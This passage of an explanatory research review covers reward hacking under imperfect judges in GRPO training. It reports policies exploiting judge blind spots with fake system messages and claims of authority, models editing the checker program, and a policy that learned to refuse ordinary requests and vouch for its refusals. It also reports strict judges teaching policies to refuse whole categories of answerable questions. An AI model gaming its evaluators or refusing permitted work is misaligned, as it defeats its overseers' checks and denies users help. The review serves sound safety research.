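They then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. Accuracy collapsed when a phrase was common at the start and usually appeared in wrong answers. Rare phrases that appeared in wrong answers tended to become rarer, even though the checker accepted every answer containing them. A non-answer is always wrong, so these results also suggest that its starting frequency largely determines whether training makes it common.

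### Predictions recorded before training

A score can look good if researchers choose it after seeing the results, so Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. Six of these runs used only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The team chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different patterns. The table shows one run from each of three settings.

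| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| | Unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone bracket | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| | Stock opening | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
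| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

In all six runs, the policy first found the pattern with the higher exposure. Using the false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in four runs, and using propensity alone would have done so in the other two.

The other four runs repeated earlier ones but added a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that had come first, and the policy began exploiting another only 10 steps later than it had the original in one run and 20 in the other. Fixing loopholes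 one at a time may therefore delay exploitation only briefly.

Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. In the main runs, it began at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure, which gives about step 60 for the first pattern in the worked example and step 120 for the second. All nine correctly predicted patterns appeared within the 90% range the team had recorded, but in the six runs with two patterns, exploitation began about a third earlier than the central estimate.

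### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

The runs used two sets of problems. The starting policy had solved the hard ones in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on easy ones.

GRPO's advantage formula explains much of this difference. As the first section showed, an accepted answer receives a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer answers in its group. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, each accepted answer in these runs receives

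√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer receives an advantage of about 2.5 (slightly less than the 2.65 in the first section, because these runs used the sample standard deviation). If the judge accepts six of eight, each receives about 0.5. An accepted non-answer therefore receives a much larger advantage on a problem that the policy usually fails to solve. In the actual runs, the judges that accepted non-answers gave them about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems.

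A high acceptance rate can also turn the average advantage negative. A pattern with propensity p and false-positive rate f has a covariance with the reward of

p × (f − q)

Light training makes the pattern more common only if f is greater than q, by the covariance formula in the first section. In the first ten steps, these judges accepted about 21% of all answers to hard problems and 64% of those to easy ones. A non-answer that they accept 60% of the time does much better than an average answer to a hard problem but slightly worse than an average answer to an easy one, so training would make it rarer on easy problems.

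Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that divides this covariance by the standard deviation of the reward, √(q(1 − q)). This raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by ranking the harmless patterns on easy problems lower. The score also helps explain the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted 30% of answers with the predicted pattern and 26% of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

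The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of two sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But experiments in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also suggest that difficulty matters. AI agents exploited the same loopholes more often when the honest solution took more work. The rate rose from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.6% to 3.4% for an older Claude model. Hard tasks may therefore make a policy more likely to cheat, as well as increase the reward for cheating.

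The order of the problems can also affect how early a policy starts using exploits. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which 0.6B and 4B policies wrote code and could exploit loopholes in the tests. Exploitation started earlier when the problems went from easy to hard than it did with many other orders, probably because few correct solutions were competing with the exploits by the end.

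### When another pattern takes over

A policy sometimes exploits one pattern first but ends up relying mostly on another. In three of the four runs where the lower-exposure pattern had the higher false-positive rate, that pattern had replaced the first one by step 300. In those three runs, it reached the threshold for exploitation 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first pattern did.

GRPO rewards an answer for doing better than its group, so a pattern loses its advantage as it becomes common. For example, a judge might accept pattern A 61% of the time and pattern B 90% of the time. Early in training, when the judge accepts about 21% of all answers, both patterns do better than average, but A spreads first because the policy writes it more often. Once nearly every answer is A, the average acceptance rate is about 61%, so A has almost no advantage, while B is still accepted 29 percentage points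 more often than average.

B can take over only if the policy still writes it. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped writing B by then, and A remained dominant. Across all experiments, a second pattern took hold in six runs, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. Exposure therefore predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, while the false-positive rate matters more for which pattern follows.

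### What a stronger policy would change

These results come from one 1.5B policy, trained for 300 steps on problems with integer answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation shared three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. The main weakness is that exploitation occurred only with artificial fine-tuning. At the policy's natural rate of writing non-answers, the timing formula would put the start of exploitation around step 10,000.

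The larger 7B policies in the two earlier studies learned to write stock openings, symbols and gibberish, although nobody had added these non-answers to the training data. The second study drew 8,192 answers per step, which may have helped. Even at the 1.5B policy's natural rate, a step of that size would contain about one non-answer. But each answer has less influence in a larger batch, so the threshold of 1.92 rewards per step probably doesn't apply to other batch sizes.

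If the judge doesn't change, neither does its false-positive rate on a particular string. A stronger policy may write that string more or less often than a weaker one, and it solves the problem more often. This raises q and reduces the advantage of non-answers, unless developers also choose harder problems. The stronger policy may also write patterns that a weaker one never produces, which an audit with a fixed list of 14 patterns would miss.

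Larger models aren't always more prone to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026), models received an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checked their solution, and they could alter that program. A 3B Qwen model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning alone, but a 7B Qwen model did not. The team then fine-tuned the 7B model on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were cheats. After the same reinforcement learning, the 7B model cheated on 96% of problems, compared with 61% for the 3B model. An 8B Llama model hardly cheated even after this fine-tuning.

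The stronger model had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Those examples ended up in the training data because the team kept every solution that passed the check, as developers commonly do. A policy can therefore acquire a high propensity to cheat from ordinary training data, and this can't be inferred from the policy's size alone.

Deng and colleagues found that some policies that cheated more at first took longer to reach the point where half their answers cheated. Sampling more answers per prompt shortened that time, because the policy was more likely to come across a rare exploit. In one of their settings, the exploit that eventually dominated was much rarer at first than other wrong programs that passed the visible tests.

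A developer can reuse the measurements of a judge's false positives but needs to measure propensity again for each new policy and after any further fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each starting policy and set of problems, about 5% of the number sampled in one training run. If a pattern appears in none of the 4,000, its exposure is at most about 0.19 in a run with 256 answers per step. That is a tenth of the lowest exposure at which they saw exploitation.

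## Doubts about a whole kind of question

The judges in the previous section accepted answers they should have rejected. A judge can also reject a correct answer, which is called a false rejection. False rejections give the policy nothing to exploit, but Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that a dozen of them can make a policy give up a whole category of questions, including ones it never saw in training. False acceptances mostly affected only the questions on which they occurred.

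### Teaching a policy to say "I don't know"

In 814 runs, Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

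Each run trained on 750 questions from one of three collections (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open) and tested on about 750 others. Training used GRPO for 120 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 questions per step, so each training question came up about five times. The KL weight was 0.2 (β = 5). The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The four main judges had 9B to 13B parameters, slightly more than the policies. Each saw only the question and the answer, and returned a probability that the answer was correct. For comparison, the team also trained policies with the answer key, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (a much stronger judge), and with the 9B Qwen judge when its prompt included the correct answer. Other runs used fixed lists of verdicts that the team had edited by hand. These runs show how a pattern of verdicts affects a policy, regardless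 of the size of the judge that might produce it.

A judge that accepts every answer it rates above 0.5 is too lenient to teach a policy to abstain. At that threshold, the Qwen judge accepted 80% of the untrained Llama's answers, including about half of the wrong ones, and the trained Llama said "I don't know" to only 1% of new questions. Raising the reward for "I don't know" has little effect, because GRPO's rescaling removes most of the difference.

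Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter by raising each judge's threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers (the 50% and 35% cuts). At a third setting, the key-matched cut, the judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

Strictness alone forces a judge to reject correct answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, then it must reject at least this share of the right ones:

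1 − A/ρ

About 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were right, so a judge that accepts only 35% of the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones, however accurate it is. At this acceptance rate, the Qwen judge's threshold was 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving that answer a 0.96 chance of being correct. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of its false rejections on TriviaQA either. When the team asked the judge the questions on which it had rejected Llama's right answers, it answered 67% of them correctly.

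### What did not reach new questions

When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy tended to memorize that answer for that question. On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the policies trained against them 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

This comparison leaves out mistakes that all the judges share. When Yue and Vance used policies trained with random errors as the baseline instead, 26% of the effect carried over. The form of the answer and the kind of question explained half to two thirds of the shared part.

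A grader whose errors followed no pattern gave an even clearer result. It accepted a wrong answer if a hash function, which turns text into an effectively random number, gave a number within a fixed 35% of its range. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers on training questions, but 35% to 36% on new questions, the same as chance.

Memorizing required repetition. In runs of equal length, seeing each question a second time added 12 points to the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, while extra steps without extra repetition added at most 3. A lenient judge still leads to more wrong answers on new questions, because the policy trained with it doesn't learn to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the lenient Qwen judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

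Correct verdicts hardly carried over to the trained policies either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained one. The rule sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where the fewest agreed, exactly as often as the trained policy abstained. They scored both from 0 to 100, using the training reward recomputed from the true answers. On average, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule, those trained with Sonnet 0.3 above it, and those whose judge saw the correct answer 1.0 above it. The last two differences could be due to chance.

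Training with these three graders corrected 1.5 to 2.0 answers per 100 new questions and turned 1.1 to 1.5 correct answers wrong. Some of these changes happen in any training. Subtracting the changes in policies whose grader had no outside knowledge leaves a gain of 0.4 to 1.2 answers per 100 from the graders' knowledge. A reward can only select among answers that the policy already writes, and learning the capital of one country does little to help a policy identify the capital of another.

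A different training setup may teach a policy more. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 7B to 8B policies trained to abstain with untrained policies that used a separate confidence measure to withhold their least certain answers. At equal answer rates, the trained policies were no better at choosing what to withhold than the best of three such measures. The original model had got about 84% of the questions that either method declined wrong, which agrees with Yue and Vance. But the trained policies also gave a net gain of about five correct answers per hundred questions answered. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 to 10,000 training questions and a KL weight of 0.001, so the figure of one answer in a hundred may hold only for small training sets and a strong KL penalty.

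### Twelve answers among 750

Seventeen of the PopQA training questions were about the capital of a state that no longer exists, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training. At the 35% cut, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

To test the effect on new questions, Yue and Vance listed 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had known and 1% of the present-day ones. The corresponding figures for the Qwen policy were 82% and 4%.

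The judge's strictness explains only part of this. When the team trained policies with the answer key and enough random rejections to make them abstain about as often as the policies trained against the judge, Llama refused 54% of the questions about former capitals and Qwen refused 18%.

The team then replaced the judge in training with a copy of the Mistral judge's rejections at the 35% cut. They changed only the verdicts on the 12 former capitals between runs. They repeated the test for Llama with a copy of the Qwen judge's rejections at the key-matched cut, where the grader is much more lenient.

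| Rejections copied from | Former capitals rejected in training | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge, 35% cut | 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| | 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| | 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| | 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen judge, key-matched cut | 0 of 12 | 5% | – |
| | 12 of 12 | 90% | – |

The last two columns give the share of known former capitals, none of them in the training set, that each policy refused. Each row averages two or three runs, which sometimes differed widely. With no former capitals rejected under the strict copy, one Llama run refused 9% and the other 54%. But every run with all 12 rejected refused more than any run with none rejected. The 12 questions accounted for only about 490 (1.6%) of the 30,720 answers sampled in a run.

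Unlike memorizing answers, this effect didn't require seeing the same questions repeatedly. On TriviaQA, the policies stopped giving known answers of the kind their judge rejected about as often after seeing 3,840 questions once as after seeing 750 questions five times.

The policies also gave up on the capitals of little-known places that still exist, so the lost category was somewhat wider than former states. They lost another category as well. The judges had often rejected correct answers to "In what country is X?", so Yue and Vance tested the trained policies on 2,569 fresh PopQA questions. After training against a judge, Llama refused 83% of the country questions that it had answered correctly and almost always consistently before training. It refused 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

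An answer key can cause similar harm. The NQ-open key is a list of short strings, and it rejected 37% to 39% of the right answers because they matched none of them. These false rejections fell on all kinds of question, and the policies learned to refuse in general. After training, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and scored lower than before, and four of the six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

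### How a policy becomes more extreme than its judge

At the 35% cut, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states on the test list and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. Across the four judges at this cut, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the questions about capitals of former states where its own judge would have accepted the answer, and Qwen refused 31% to 58%.

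The reward partly explains this. If a policy can tell only what kind of question it faces, its expected reward for answering is the judge's average acceptance rate for that kind, and its reward for refusing is 0.5. The best strategy is then to answer every question of the kinds where the judge accepts more than half the answers, and to refuse every question of the kinds where it accepts fewer. The OLMo judge accepted 16% of answers about former capitals and 54% of answers about present-day ones, so this strategy would refuse all the questions about former capitals and none about present-day ones.

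This would also explain why four rejections were enough to make Llama refuse most of the category. If the five former-state questions that Llama got wrong also earned no reward, answering was rewarded on only 8 of the 17 questions, just under half. But the account doesn't fit the results at the key-matched cut, where the Qwen judge rejected only 30% of the former capitals on the test list and Llama still refused 42%. Yue and Vance also found that a rule based on expected reward, with nothing fitted to the data, failed to predict how the judges' effects differed.

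### Why the loss is hard to notice

At equal abstention, policies trained with strict judges refused no more questions they could answer than policies trained with equally strict random rejections did (25.5 versus 26.6 per 100 new questions). The judges only changed which of these questions the policies refused. Llama knew only 11 former capitals among its 750 ordinary test questions, so losing all of them would lower its accuracy by about 1.5 points.

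The loss can also begin at a cut that looks like a good choice. With the Qwen judge at the key-matched cut, Llama scored 81.0, compared with 81.7 at the default threshold, and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it refused an average of 42% of the questions about former capitals, with single runs ranging from 10% to 68%. With the Gemma and OLMo judges, the refusal rates were only 3% and 7% at this cut, but 91% and 89% at the 35% cut.

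A majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, did not prevent the loss. It rejected 11 of the 12 training answers for one policy and 10 for the other, and the policies refused 95% (Llama) and 85% (Qwen) of the questions about former capitals. The judges came from different developers but were unsure about the same questions. On PopQA, when one of the four main judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also did in 76% to 88% of cases. The panel separated right from wrong answers better than its members did, so a more lenient setting might prevent the loss, but the team did not train a policy with one.

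To find out whether the policies had forgotten the capitals, Yue and Vance blocked them from writing "I don't know" or similar phrases. On the questions about former capitals that the policies had refused, Llama then answered correctly 95% of the time and Qwen 90%, averaged over the four judges at the 35% cut. The answers were usually the same as before training. Training with the judges had therefore affected the policies' willingness to answer much more than their knowledge. With refusals blocked, policies trained with the strict Qwen judge were 1.8 points less accurate than the untrained ones across all test questions, so they had also lost a little knowledge.

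By contrast, the four Qwen policies that learned to refuse everything were right on only 4% of questions when forced to answer, compared with 26% for the untrained policy, and often produced no answer.

### Patterns that a policy can recognize

The judge doesn't evaluate answers to new questions, so its verdicts in training can affect those answers only if the verdicts depend on the kind of question and the policy can detect that kind. Yue and Vance tested this explanation by placing errors with and without a visible pattern. They measured transfer as the effect on new questions divided by the effect on training questions.

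| What the grader did | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejected right answers on a random half of each type of question | 0.04 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejected right answers as a strict judge does | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepted wrong answers if they were long | 0.67 |
| Rejected most right answers on eight types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

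In the clearest comparison, one grader rejected answers on eight types of question, and the other rejected them on a random half of the questions of every type. Both made false rejections, but only the first followed a rule that the policy could apply to new questions. Similarly, transfer was 0.26 with a copy of a judge's rejections and about zero when the team moved the same number of rejections to questions chosen by a hash.

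The result for long answers shows that the form of an answer can spread too, since a policy can use the same form for any question, and here that sometimes helped. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered NQ-open questions in full sentences and got right about a third of those it had previously got wrong, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. These figures exclude questions Llama refused, and Sonnet, which checked the answers, may have graded a few too leniently.

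A direct test found no clear difference between how false rejections and false acceptances spread once the team accounted for the patterns in each. In practice, a judge's false rejections tend to be more patterned. At the 35% cut, the correlation between verdicts on different answers to the same question was 0.53 for false rejections and 0.22 for false acceptances. A strict judge's rejection of a right answer therefore depends largely on the question, while its acceptance of a wrong one depends more on the particular answer.

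Research on image classifiers had found a similar difference between random and patterned errors in training labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) showed that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018), a network trained on handwritten digits reached nearly 100% accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong at random. When the same number of wrong labels was concentrated in groups of similar images, accuracy dropped to about 80%.

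Drory and colleagues explain this by showing that a network tends to predict the most common label among similar training examples. Scattered errors rarely change which label is most common, but an annotator who marks every poodle as a cat changes the most common label for all poodles. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) likewise found that networks can tolerate even patterned errors, as long as the correct label stays slightly more common than any other. When a policy is asked about a former state that was not in its training data, the similar examples are the 12 training questions.

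The comparison is limited because random wrong labels point to many different classes and partly cancel out, while false rejections all push the policy toward the same alternative, "I don't know". This is why random rejections also caused refusals here.

False rejections do less harm when the policy can avoid them. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, an answer checker rejected correct arithmetic written in a common format. The policy switched to another format and, after a delay, reached about the same final accuracy. Llama could not do this for a question about the Roman Empire's capital, because the only other way to earn a reward was to refuse.

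Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They also found that errors a policy can't exploit usually reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. The capitals example fits this description if one looks only at average accuracy, but the policy lost almost all its accuracy on questions about capitals.

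### The policy's own vote as the grader

If so little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions, a policy may be able to learn to abstain without a judge. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, the shared answer became the key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This required sampling 24,000 short answers in total, whereas a judge has to score up to 30,720 answers in every run.

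Averaged over both policies and all three question sets, training with this vote scored 0.2 points below training with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. None of the 18 runs produced a policy that refused every question. Of the questions about former capitals that each policy could answer before training, Llama refused 11% and Qwen refused 9%. When the vote required all 32 samples to agree, those rates rose to 59% for Llama and 24% for Qwen.

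The vote failed in one of the six combinations, Qwen on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Because "I don't know" earns 0.5, the vote should reward only answers that are right at least half the time. In the other five combinations, answers were that accurate once 8 to 23 of the 32 samples agreed, depending on the combination. Qwen was overconfident on TriviaQA, so 29 samples had to agree. Its answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded too many wrong answers and the policy learned to answer almost every question.

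Raising the requirement to 27 samples fixed the problem, but finding the right number requires labeled questions. Estimates for this combination ranged from 15 to 31 with 100 labeled questions, so a developer would probably need more than 100. Better graders also kept an advantage over the vote. Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher on average, and the judge that saw the correct answers scored 3.1 points higher.

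The vote also has to stay fixed during training. If the policy's current answers decide the vote, the policy can get a higher reward by making its answers agree, whether or not they are right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a 3B policy learning to do this on science questions. For two unrelated problems, it worked out the correct solution but gave 0 as its final answer. Every sample did the same, so the answer received the full reward.

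He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence typically improve the model at first and then make it worse. These rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, so they help only where its confidence matches its accuracy. A fixed vote prevents the model from earning reward by making its answers agree, but it also fails when the model is confidently wrong, as Qwen was on TriviaQA.

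### How far the result may extend

The experiments covered only short factual answers, and both of the lost categories came from PopQA. Each setting had two to six runs. In another 446 runs with three smaller policies, the judges' rejections also affected new questions, but more weakly.

The KL penalty probably helped confine accepted mistakes to their own questions and preserve the policies' knowledge. With the penalty, training changed 8% to 17% of the answers to new questions. Without it, training changed 22% to 94%, and Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 39% in two runs with a lenient judge. In another run without the penalty, a small Granite policy answered 590 of 718 test questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. The sentence resembles the non-answers in the previous section, and it spread because the policy could use it for any question.

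Yue and Vance also looked for the effect in a task where a model should help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. Two untrained models answered 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the answers. The judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category. The task therefore could not test whether such a pattern would spread, and the team didn't train a policy on it. It remains unknown whether a judge that rejected most answers about medication, for example, would teach a policy to refuse harmless questions about it.

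## Judges distilled from larger models

Distillation trains a small judge to imitate a larger one, its teacher. It can bring the small judge's scores close to the teacher's at a much lower cost, but the small judge may also learn the teacher's mistakes. A policy could then exploit those mistakes, and a developer who used the teacher to check the result would not detect the problem.

### Small judges taught by gpt-oss-120b

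Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as both the teacher and the gold judge. The teacher scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen3 models to predict those scores. They then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The judges ranged from a fifth of the policy's size to 3.5 times its size.

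Policies exploited the judges that gave only a score, at every judge size. Most policies eventually received the maximum score from the judge they were trained against, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the decline and raised the peak, as in the earlier experiments on overoptimization. With the 14B judge, the team tried KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1 (β from 1,000 down to 10), and none prevented the decline.

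Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. They first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then practiced with GRPO. If the teacher's score was s and the judge's was ŝ, the judge earned

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

so a score that was three points off still earned 0.89. This practice mainly taught the judges to finish their output in the right format.

Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges received steadily higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By these scores, an 8B policy trained against a 4B judge was excellent.

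The scores were misleading. The team read about 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and vouch for its own refusals. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b already warned about answers written to manipulate the score, and several attempts to improve the instructions did not help.

The same policy also exploited a judge that was not used in its training. GPT-4.1 gave it 89.6% on the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark. Of the 28 published models in the comparison, only OpenAI's o3 did better. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two Qwen policies did not match its overall performance. But a second Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also by manipulating the judge.

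These reasoning judges were small, but running them took a fair amount of compute. The 8B judge generated about 980 tokens per verdict, and the team set aside as many GPUs to run the judge as to train the policy.

### What the teacher's reasoning added

Further comparisons show which part of the judges' training mattered. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test answers, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

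| Judge | Training | Agreement | Teacher's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning | Teacher's reasoning, then practice | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | Teacher's reasoning, then practice | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning | Practice only | 85.1 | Declined |
| 8B, reasoning | Practice only | 86.0 | Declined |
| 14B, score only | Teacher's scores | 87.8 | Declined |
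| 14B, score only | Teacher's scores and rubrics | 89.7 | Declined |

The judges trained by practice alone also wrote out their reasoning, but they never saw the teacher's. For the 4B judge, training without the teacher's reasoning lowered agreement by less than one point but reversed the outcome, so reasoning before scoring was not enough by itself.

The last judge in the table used a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each prompt, both in its own training and when scoring the policies. It had the highest agreement of all the judges, but the policies still exploited it. Giving a judge the teacher's rubrics did not have the same effect as training it on the teacher's reasoning.

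The team also distilled 8B judges from shorter reasoning. Agreement was 79.9 with low effort (43 tokens on average), 86.0 with medium effort (200 tokens) and 89.3 with high effort (982 tokens). By the teacher's measure, the policies were worst with the low-effort judge and best with the high-effort one. The low-effort judge had about a quarter fewer training examples, so the length of its reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

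Agreement predicted the outcome poorly because the test answers included none from a policy trained to get high scores.

### Inheritance or elimination

If a policy learns to write bad answers that fool the small judge but not its teacher, its score from the teacher falls. If the answers fool both, both scores rise. Learning the teacher's reasoning could therefore have produced the misleading scores in two ways. The small judge may have learned to accept bad answers that its teacher accepts (inheritance), or it may have learned to reject bad answers that its teacher rejects (elimination), which would leave only the weaknesses that both already had.

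Inheritance and elimination both predict that the policies would fool the teacher when the judge had learned from the teacher's reasoning, but not when the judge had trained by practice alone. Under elimination, a judge trained by practice alone may have had the same weakness as the teacher along with others that were easier to find, and the policies would have exploited the easier ones first.

Other results fit elimination better. The same behavior also fooled GPT-4.1, which had not taught the judge, so the weakness is not specific to gpt-oss-120b, and the Qwen3 judges may have had it before distillation. However, OpenAI made both models, so they may share weaknesses that the Qwen3 models lack. The 1.7B judge also learned from the teacher's reasoning, but the teacher's scores for policies trained against it peaked and then declined, although less severely than with a score-only judge of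 the same size. Imitating the teacher was evidently not enough if the judge remained easy to fool in other ways. The late jump in scores with the larger judges also fits elimination, since the policies may have taken a long time to find a weakness that remained.

Elimination therefore explains somewhat more, but inheritance may have contributed. One could test this directly by showing the manipulative answers to the judges trained by practice alone and to the original Qwen3 models. If they also scored the answers highly, the weakness did not come from the teacher. Liu and colleagues do not report such a test.

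In either case, the teacher can't independently check a policy trained by its own student. The probe-based judge in the first section had the same problem, but people also compared those policies' answers blind. A blind comparison would probably have exposed the refusals here.

### When a strong model learns from a weak one

Research on learning from labels gives a more hopeful picture of how a strong model responds to a weak model's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. To measure success, they compared the larger model with its weak supervisor and with a copy of itself trained on correct labels:

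gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and that copy. A student that reproduced every one of the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, would recover none of it.

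On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. The method worked worst on the task closest to judging, where students learned to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, as a reward model does. They recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task.

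Larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though their training rewarded agreement. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty reproducing the mistakes of smaller ones from limited data. But students much stronger than their supervisor also began to overfit. Their accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the recovered share of the gap by 15 percentage points.

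The team reduced this copying by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the typical share recovered on the language benchmarks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The team warns that future models may copy more mistakes, because those models may be much better at predicting what their supervisors will say.

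Later work has mostly confirmed both the gains and their limits. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on the supervisor and the student knowing different things. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error, concludes that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and advises against training the student for too long. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained on weak labels still do worse than those trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when new examples differ from the training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) raises a similar concern about reward models trained on weak labels and applied to a different set of preferences.

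Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of why a student can ignore some mistakes. They study an idealized student that can represent only certain patterns. A supervisor's error then splits into one part that the student can represent and another that it can't. In the simplest case, measured in squared error,

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

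student's error = error with correct labels + representable part

The student learns in full the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest, so two equally accurate supervisors can have very different value for the same student. In one example, supervisors with the same average error of 5 lead to a student error of either 3 or 6. This would happen, for instance, if the student's error with correct labels was 2 and the representable part of the supervisor's error was either 1 or 4. The results cover only squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, so they don't describe a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

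### Copying labels and maximizing a score

A student trained on labels learns to predict the supervisor's labels on a fixed set of examples, so ignoring a rare supervisor mistake increases its loss only slightly. A policy generates the answers that the judge scores, so training can steer it toward the judge's mistakes, and a rare mistake can end up determining most of its answers.

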